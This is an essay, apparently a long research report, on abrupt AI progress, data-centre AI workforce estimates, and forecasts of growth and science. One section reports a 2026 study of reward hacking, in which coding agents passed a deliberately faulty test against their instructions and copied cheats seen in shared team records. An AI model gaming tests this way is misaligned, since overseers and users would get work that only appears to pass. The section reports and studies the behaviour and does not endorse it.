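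Unsupervised work becomes practical much sooner if a computer can do the checking. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. A model that fails at most of the problems it tries can still be useful there, because nobody has to read its failed proofs. In other kinds of work, an early sign of the switch to unsupervised work would be employers checking only a sample of what an AI produces, instead of all of it.

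### Skipping the awkward tools

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave another reason why steady progress might have an abrupt effect. He argued that to use intermediate AI tools, firms have to do a lot of tedious work, such as changing their procedures and connecting the tools to their data. An AI that could join a firm like a remote employee would need much less of this, since it could use the same accounts, documents and messages as everyone else. If such an AI arrives before firms have adapted to the weaker tools, much of AI's economic value could come all at once.

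Firms may even have good reason to wait. Suppose a tool costs $1 million to integrate and then saves $40,000 a month, so it pays for itself after 25 months. If a much better AI makes it obsolete after 18 months, the firm has lost $280,000. So the faster managers expect AI to improve, the less they should spend on adapting to current AI.

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner as saying it is "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. It is too early to judge that forecast, but programmers at least have not skipped the intermediate tools. They adopted software that completed lines of code, then chatbots that wrote longer passages, then agents that edit whole projects. By January 2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, though it could not yet replace a software engineer.

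But programming may be a poor guide to other work, because code is already text on a computer and often comes with automatic tests, which makes AI tools unusually easy to add. Aschenbrenner's argument is more plausible for a hospital or an insurer with records scattered across old systems. It would be supported if firms in such industries postponed AI projects while agents became able to operate their existing software unaided.

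### Chips that already exist

A new AI model can run on existing chips, including the chips it was trained on, the day it is finished, whereas a new jet engine has to go into production before it can have much effect.

Grace replies that nearly all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it only replaces a slightly worse one. She thinks easy copying can amplify a jump that has already happened but cannot create one.

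This seems right, but the amplification could be very large. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a model. If it replaces them with a model that gets 10% more done, it gains the equivalent of 10,000 extra copies of the old one. If the new model can be trusted to do accounts without supervision and the old one could not, the company gains up to 100,000 copies that can work as unsupervised accountants. Chips therefore matter most when a model also crosses one of the thresholds above.

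OpenAI demonstrated this in September 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. It had also noticed a "step change" in the performance of an internal model, so it set agents running that model to work on all the unsolved problems. The agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours after the first of them started. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down, and that the proof shows it can. Another AI model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

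OpenAI only had to redirect chips for this, not build a data centre. The model improved first, as we would expect from Grace's reply. Outsiders can follow data centre construction to estimate how large this kind of amplification could be, but not when a model worth amplifying will appear.

### A single insight

If AI lacks only one simple idea, discovering it could produce a jump. Grace lists some reasons to think intelligence might be simple. Evolution found it relatively quickly, and the kinds of thinking needed to play Go may be most of what other intellectual work requires. But deep learning, the method behind today's models, may already be the right idea. In that case, AI mostly needs more chips and adjustments, which suggests gradual progress.

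Grace counters that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused jumps. She would change her mind given strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The comparison with chimpanzees is inconclusive, because people may owe their success mostly to language and to what they learn from one another. An engineer aiming for human-like abilities might have been able to build a somewhat worse version of them with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

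The reasoning models of 2024 are the best recent test of whether one idea can cause a jump. They came from a fairly simple and very valuable idea, and progress was faster afterwards, which is evidence that one idea can change the rate. But the immediate gain was about nine months of progress on Epoch's index, less than a tenth of what AI Impacts would count as a jump. Someone may still find a better idea, and the history of earlier ones can't rule this out.

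An insight of this kind would give little warning. The first sign would probably be a small experiment in which a model did much better than others trained with the same computing power. The developers would then have to repeat the experiment at a larger scale, which could give people inside the company weeks or months of notice and everyone else none.

### A jump seen only from outside

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems, all by a model it had not released. This would have looked like an enormous leap to anyone who judged AI by the products on sale, though people who followed OpenAI's announcements had more warning.

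In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane, a subject the mathematician Paul Erdős raised in 1946. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results from an early version of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. Finding all ten solutions would have cost a customer roughly $2,000 at the prices of an existing OpenAI model.

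The Navier–Stokes announcement on 8 September revealed that OpenAI had an even stronger model. According to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), the model solved up to nearly 48% of a selected set of open problems, almost three times Astra's best result. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that training had begun on 28 August and that the model had already solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The pace had surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians and prompted discussions about how to prepare the field.

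By 6 October the public already knew that the model existed and was exceptionally good at mathematics. That day it learned how broad the results were, what some of them were, and how little effort most had taken. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One proof shows that no algorithm can decide whether any given equation has a solution in fractions. Another shows that certain numbers do not lie in a large region from which the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved at the time, would exclude them. One mathematician remarked that nobody had imagined proving so strong a partial result without proving the hypothesis itself.

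OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, but the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure.

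The release also gave a better idea of how often the model fails. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). By OpenAI's count, the model therefore made progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%, far below the 48% on the selected set, though the two sets may have differed in difficulty. The total also depends on how many problems OpenAI tried, so 372 results do not represent 37 times as much progress as the ten in August. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript also invalidated two others that depended on it.

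This model was released 39 days after its training began, so it could not have been hidden for longer than that. The "step change" that OpenAI noticed may have been a real jump in mathematical ability, but nobody outside the company can work out how many years of progress it represents without a longer series of scores on the same problems.

People using released models were also closer to the frontier than the October release might suggest. Willison recounts that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, two weeks before OpenAI began training its model. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but he says he got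 no answer about training. If the model learned from their drafts, its Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence of a jump, though the drafts would not explain hundreds of results in other areas.

A company is more likely to cause such a surprise if it waits a long time to release a model after training it. In this case, the partial announcements gave useful warning. Someone who read on 21 September that OpenAI was preparing mathematicians for rapid progress had 15 days' notice of the manuscripts, but OpenAI could have given none.

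## Estimating the size and output of a data-centre workforce

The size of a data-centre workforce on its first day depends mainly on how many chips its owner can free up. An AI company has to train a model only once, and each copy then costs only the chips and electricity to run it. A hospital that needs a hundred more radiologists, by contrast, has to wait years for people to train.

Most of those chips would already be in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for their output grows roughly tenfold. A company that wanted a large workforce at short notice would probably have to take chips from paying customers or from its own research, much as OpenAI redirected chips to the Millennium Prize Problems.

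### Counting copies

To read or write one token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for that token. The number of copies is then:

copies = usable computing power ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per worker)

Suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 4 × 10¹¹ operations. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, it needs 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. A million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second supply 10²¹, enough for 50 million copies, which is also the population of Amodei's imagined country. This estimate is a maximum, and its inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration.

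Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. To write each token, they have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of everything the copy has read and written. One fetch of the parameters can serve hundreds of copies at once, but each copy has its own record, which grows as the job gets longer. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) assumes that chips running models achieve 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which would reduce the 50 million copies to between 2.5 and 15 million.

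The formula also leaves out the computation needed for reading. An agent may read 25 tokens of code and instructions for every token it writes, and reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one.

Better figures for chips are now available. At the end of 2025, the world had about 1.9 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 1.5 million of its GB300s. These perform 10 to 15 times as many operations a second as the chip in the example, and together they could in theory run 2.1 billion copies of the 200-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 real test runs and found that chips achieve about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. The 65% figure alone reduces the total to 1.4 billion copies, and allowing for reading reduces it much further.

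Epoch did a fuller calculation, including memory limits, for Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model at the time. The table converts Epoch's results into the number of copies that could each write 50 tokens a second, and compares them with the results of the simple formula, adjusted for reading and for the 65%.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, Kimi K2.6 | Copies of Kimi K2.6 | Copies of the 200-billion-parameter model, by formula |
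|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million | 150 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million | 53 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million | 11 million |

Kimi K2.6 uses fewer parameters per token, so the chips can run more copies of it on short jobs. This advantage disappears on long jobs, because Epoch's calculation also includes the computation needed to relate each token to all earlier ones. The bottom row may be too pessimistic for agents that can reuse the stored record of what they have already read.

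These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and no single company controls them all. According to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world total in 2025. A company with a tenth of the total could run a quarter as many copies as the table shows, which for Kimi K2.6 is between 2.5 million and 100 million.

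Growth in operations per second can also understate growth in potential AI labour. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

### From copies to workers

A copy can work all 168 hours of the week, as many as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. But an hour of a copy's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

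Epoch's 2025 estimate compared AI and human work by counting tokens in two ways. The first converts the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, into roughly 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day. The second is based on software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on these, so it would need 800,000 to 8 million to match a day's work.

The two methods give very different results. In the first example, 15 million copies are left if chips run at 30% of their rated speed. If each writes 50 tokens a second around the clock, together they produce about 65 trillion tokens a day. That is the work of 270 million people by the first method and of 8 to 81 million by the second. The second method seems better because it measures what a model needs to finish a job, but it covers only software tasks that the model can do.

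The quality of the work is harder to include in the estimate. If a model succeeds at half its attempts and a computer can recognise the successes, each success takes two attempts on average, so the effective workforce is half as large. If only a person can recognise them, output may depend more on how many people are available to check the work than on how many copies of the model are running.

Human checking also limits how much money AI saves. Epoch AI put the cost of having GPT-5 do an hour-long debugging task at $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. If the engineer then spends 20 minutes checking the result, the check costs $17 to $33, more than the AI's work, so making the AI cheaper would save little. But the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so cost soon stops being much of an obstacle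 for work that needs no human check.

### Published estimates

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey, collects some early guesses. Tom Davidson expected companies to be able to run 3 million copies of GPT-5 in parallel and 30 million of GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected many millions of AGIs, perhaps equivalent to 100 million people. In 2025, the *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a detailed scenario, forecast that a leading company would run about a million superintelligent copies at the end of 2027. Each would think at 50 times human speed, and together they would use only 6% of the company's computing power.

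Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough chips for about 7 million digital workers on the tasks AI could then do, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch also tried an older method, dividing the company's computing power by that of a human brain, taken to be about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and got only about 100,000 workers.

The newest estimate, in Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), is based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that four chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply in 2025, by value. Li and Bye used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run.

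| Estimate | Chips | Model | Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by tokens | OpenAI's, 2025 | GPT-5 | 7 million workers |
| Epoch AI, by brain | OpenAI's, 2025 | Any | 100,000 workers |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's, end of 2027 | Superintelligent | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| Li and Bye | World production, 2025–27 | Today's best | 33–171 million copies, with the hours of 140–700 million workers |
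| Li and Bye | World production, 2025–27 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion copies, with the hours of 8 billion workers |

The estimates differ partly because some cover one company and others the whole world. The choice of model matters at least as much, since switching to the cheaper DeepSeek model multiplies Li and Bye's number of copies by 11 to 58. The other big input is the number of tokens a day's work takes, which varies 33-fold within Epoch's 2025 estimate alone and depends on the kind of job. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which agents' coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code.

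For planning, a reasonable central guess is tens of millions of workers at one company within a few years, but this could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The chips may also exist before there is enough work for them. Li and Bye estimate that if only a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If recent trends continue, the leading AI companies' annual revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices would probably fall if supply exceeded demand, and owners might then put more of the spare capacity into research.

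Growth after the first day could matter more than the starting size. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the AI population was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold and efficiency gains let the same computing power run ten times as many copies of a given quality. In the decade after AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, it grows fivefold a year in their conservative case and 25-fold in their aggressive case, while human research effort grows by about 4%. The conservative case assumes that training runs stop growing and that there is no software feedback loop.

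The world has roughly ten million human researchers. If AI matched their combined effort in a given year, then in the conservative case it would supply the effort of 1.25 billion researchers three years later, while the number of human researchers would have risen to about 11 million.

But the tenfold gain in efficiency applies to a fixed level of ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse derive it partly from the falling price of matching GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Companies tend to use newer models, which may need more computing power for each job, so the number of copies of the *best* model probably grows by much less than 25-fold. Each copy is also more capable, so research effort does not necessarily grow more slowly.

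The supply of chips is also uncertain. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. But the computing power sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The total cannot outgrow sales forever, so its growth should slow towards 2.5-fold a year unless sales start growing faster.

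### How much useful work extra labour yields

A workforce ten times larger may not get ten times as much done. Programming offers the best evidence, because AI already does much of it and programmers keep detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

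Amdahl's law shows how this could happen. Suppose writing code used to take 36% of the time needed for a release, and the other work still takes as long as it did. Writing code 2.8 times as fast then makes releases 1.3 times as frequent. Even infinitely fast coding would make them only 1.6 times as frequent. A data-centre workforce would have to take over testing, design and decisions about what to build before increasing its size could make releases much more frequent.

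*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain. The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that it has accepted into its software) and reached the target in the tenth month. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the number of fixes needed afterwards. The extra changes were also larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

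The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on how much developers could use it. It also didn't assign the tools at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Compared with their own earlier output, developers produced about 12% more immediately after adopting AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. With stricter controls for the calendar month, the total gain was about 50%.

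These results don't contradict those of Demirer, Musolff and Yang, because a merged pull request is an intermediate product. A company can merge twice as many without releasing twice as much software that customers want. The steady reversal rate still shows that the additional code was not mostly junk.

Unlimited access to AI took ten months to double output even at a company that was eager for it, which matters for anyone expecting a sudden transition. Three stronger Claude models came out during the study, and AI users' gains were not clearly larger after any of them. This is weak evidence, because the data did not show which model each developer used. An AI that could run whole projects alone might skip much of the adjustment that took place over those ten months.

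The main drawback was weaker human checking. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar pattern across 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For a highly automated group of developers it calls "fleet operators", the share fell from an already low 50% or so in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. A company can therefore get more output from its AI workers by checking them less, but the resulting problems may go unnoticed until something fails.

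A large workforce also needs work that can be divided. The economist Phil Trammell argued in July 2026, in a report listed by Epoch AI, that even millions of AI researchers might be limited by how well they could split up a problem and recombine the results. OpenAI's attempt at about 4,000 mathematical problems was easy to divide because each agent could work without waiting for the others. A million agents would help much less with a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

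### Differences from a human workforce

AI workers in a data centre could share knowledge far more easily than people do. If one copy finds a better way to process insurance claims, its owner can give the method to every other copy as written notes or train it into the next version. The owner can also move every copy to a new job within hours, whereas people need time to retrain and may refuse to move. A single company could own the entire workforce and give every worker the same instruction.

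Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, because they share the same training. Suppose three human reviewers each miss a certain kind of fault 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three will miss it once in a thousand cases. If three copies of a model have the same error rate but always make the same mistakes, all three will miss it once in ten cases. Real copies fall between these extremes because their answers vary a little. Even so, adding copies of the same model as reviewers will usually improve reliability less than adding different people.

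Copies can also pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated.

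Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of their work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence telling teams that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

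Seeing a teammate cheat had a much larger effect. The rates below come from several experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat, in nearly every case rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
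| An accepted cheat, plus a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, plus the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it went on to cheat. Acceptance made agents more likely to copy a cheat, but a rejected cheat still showed them a method that worked.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round by design, and 64 others always submitted honest code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12% by then. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Not all of this was copying, because in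 another experiment, seeing honest teammates fail the test also led some agents to cheat.

The habit of cheating did not always last. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Replacing agents regularly might limit the spread of cheating, though it would also discard some of what they had learned.

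All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary work. The rates also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A company that staffs its whole workforce with one model should therefore test that model in groups, on work like its own, because every worker will share any weaknesses the model has.

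## Forecasting growth and science after a jump

A forecaster who has settled on a number of AI workers still has to estimate how much faster technology would improve, how much this would add to output, and how soon firms and governments would use it. Errors at each step multiply, so published forecasts differ widely, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) shows by comparing several. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates amount to about 0.12% of extra growth a year for ten years. A Goldman Sachs study estimates that AI could add 7% to world output over a decade, while Aschenbrenner suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by 2030.

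### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of technological progress will more likely than not happen in the decade after AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, unless the world agrees to slow down. If the past century had gone ten times as fast, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

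They use Jones's research equation, but apply it to technology in the whole economy instead of AI software:

yearly growth of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponents come from earlier work on data from 1930 to 2015. Research effort grew by about 4% a year over that period, so the equation gives steady growth in A of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

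To make progress ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to rise about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Ideas then also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to keep growing by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by 29, which brings the total increase to about 620-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which under the equation gives more than 300 years of progress.

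But research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run them. A second version of the calculation includes these and gives thinking a weight of 70%, roughly its share of research spending. If the physical inputs do not grow, thinking has to increase about 7,000-fold instead of 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, which is still far less than ten million.

This version assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold and the pace of progress about 2.5-fold. A century of progress would then take at least 40 years unless the laboratories grew too. The conclusion depends much more on this elasticity than on whether there are ten million AI researchers or a billion.

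MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version, suggested by Trammell, in which extra researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. Under this assumption, ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear.

Their main reply is that physical inputs would not stay fixed, because companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and automate them. They add that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could account for a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. That would satisfy the definition, but most people would notice it much less than a century's worth of progress in medicine.

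They treat industrial growth separately because even when people know how to make something, the factory still has to be built. An industrial explosion would begin once robots could do most physical work, so that factories could build more factories without waiting for people. Suppose an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of such factories are doing so at any time. The number of factories would then double about every two and a half years. People would have to build the first capable robots, so this growth would start fairly gradually. AI systems working in data centres could therefore transform science several years before they had much effect on the supply of houses or cars.

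### What growth models imply

Economists usually model automation by dividing the economy's work into tasks. If machines can do every task, including making more machines, a shortage of workers no longer limits output, which can grow far faster than it does today. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit how fast output can grow.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. They work out what would happen if AI did some share of the economy's work in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed:

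new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the automated share, measured by its cost, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of the economy automated | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| 33% (roughly all thinking work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
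| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

With Jones and Tonetti's main value of 0.3, an unlimited supply of perfect AI accountants, lawyers and programmers would make the economy only about a fifth larger. The last 1% of tasks matters more than all the others, because doing more of the others can't make up for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this last 1% would be humans checking AI's work.

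Under the formula, everyone whose work AI takes over is left idle. If those people and the equipment they used could move to the remaining tasks, and do them as well as the people already there, automating a third of the economy would raise output by nearly 80% instead of about 20%. Many accountants could not quickly become electricians, so the true figure is probably in between.

Growth may also face other limits once the economy no longer needs human thinking. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that growth will then accelerate and that physical capital, such as machines and buildings, will become the scarce input.

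Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation over time, in a model where it produces new ideas that speed up further automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030. It becomes infinite around 2060 if AI eventually automates every task. (Ord's objection to infinite growth applies here too.)

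History offers some support for the weak-links argument. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an essay by Jones, who points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth did not speed up. But none of those inventions could do nearly all intellectual work, so they are better evidence about partial automation than about AGI.

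The simulations also depend on an uncertain measurement. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call heroic. They find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

A historical rate is also a poor guide to a jump, in which AI might learn to do many tasks within a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti start automation too late, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough.

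### What economists and AI specialists expect

The most detailed survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts of average yearly growth in American GDP over the five years ending in 2030 and the five years ending in 2050. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The economists and AI specialists were only about one in forty of the 4,866 experts they had contacted.

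Respondents gave an overall forecast and separate forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or even days. It outperforms all freelance software engineers and paralegals, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario requires AI to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but doesn't specify how widely firms would use it.

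| Group | To 2030, overall | To 2030, rapid | To 2050, overall | To 2050, rapid (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Expert forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

The figures are medians, and the range runs from the median low forecast (a 10% chance of slower growth) to the median high forecast (a 10% chance of faster growth). Growth of 3.5% would be high for the United States, but it has happened before. The last ten-year period with growth above that rate was 1992–2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

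Economists forecast growth below 4% even when they assume the rapid scenario, so the low probability they gave it, 14%, is not the main reason their forecasts are modest. Their most common explanation was that businesses took decades to benefit from electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues calculated that forecasters disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it will arrive. Better AI models alone may therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

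These views of AI progress may already be out of date. In the moderate scenario for 2030, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. By November 2026, METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra could complete about half of the five-day tasks in its tests. But the scenario also requires advances in robotics and other fields.

Surveys are also sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to use the machines. Slow adoption could explain part of this 69-year gap. But different framings of the question can move such answers by 10 to 15 years, so neither date deserves much weight.

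### Experiments, trials and construction

Some of the limits on growth are physical. In November 2026, Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer argued that intelligence can improve the choice of experiment but cannot shorten the experiment itself. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates researchers who choose one idea at a time and test it. With probability β, a researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas are good, the chance of choosing a good one is:

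chance = β + (1 − β) × r

When good ideas are very rare, a researcher with a β of 0.9 finds them at most nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. In Luuk's simulations, the researcher with the higher β was 8.6 times as fast in digital work and 8.9 times as fast in physical work, where each test took 100 times as long. Even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time for the physical work, compared with 9.4 for the digital work. When some steps also needed slow official approval, the higher-β researcher was only 2.8 times as fast in digital work.

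The ninefold ceiling depends on the β assumed for human researchers. If it is 0.01, the ceiling is 90-fold, and nobody has measured the real value. The lower limit on time is more convincing, but it applies to each test, and a large workforce could run many at once.

Suppose a chemist has 1,000 candidate materials and each test takes a month. Testing them one after another would take 83 years, while 1,000 laboratories could finish in a month. But if the work is a chain of 20 tests, each depending on the result of the last, it takes 20 months however many laboratories there are. AI could shorten the chain by guessing several results in advance and preparing for each, or by replacing some tests with simulations.

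MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to be useful in biochemistry, materials science and robotics, and they expect AI to learn more from old data. But a simulation is only as accurate as the knowledge it is built on, and researchers have to check it against real-world results when they study something unfamiliar. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields largely avoid this limit. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results in October are the kind of progress to expect in those fields, but they are little evidence of how fast AI could advance medicine.

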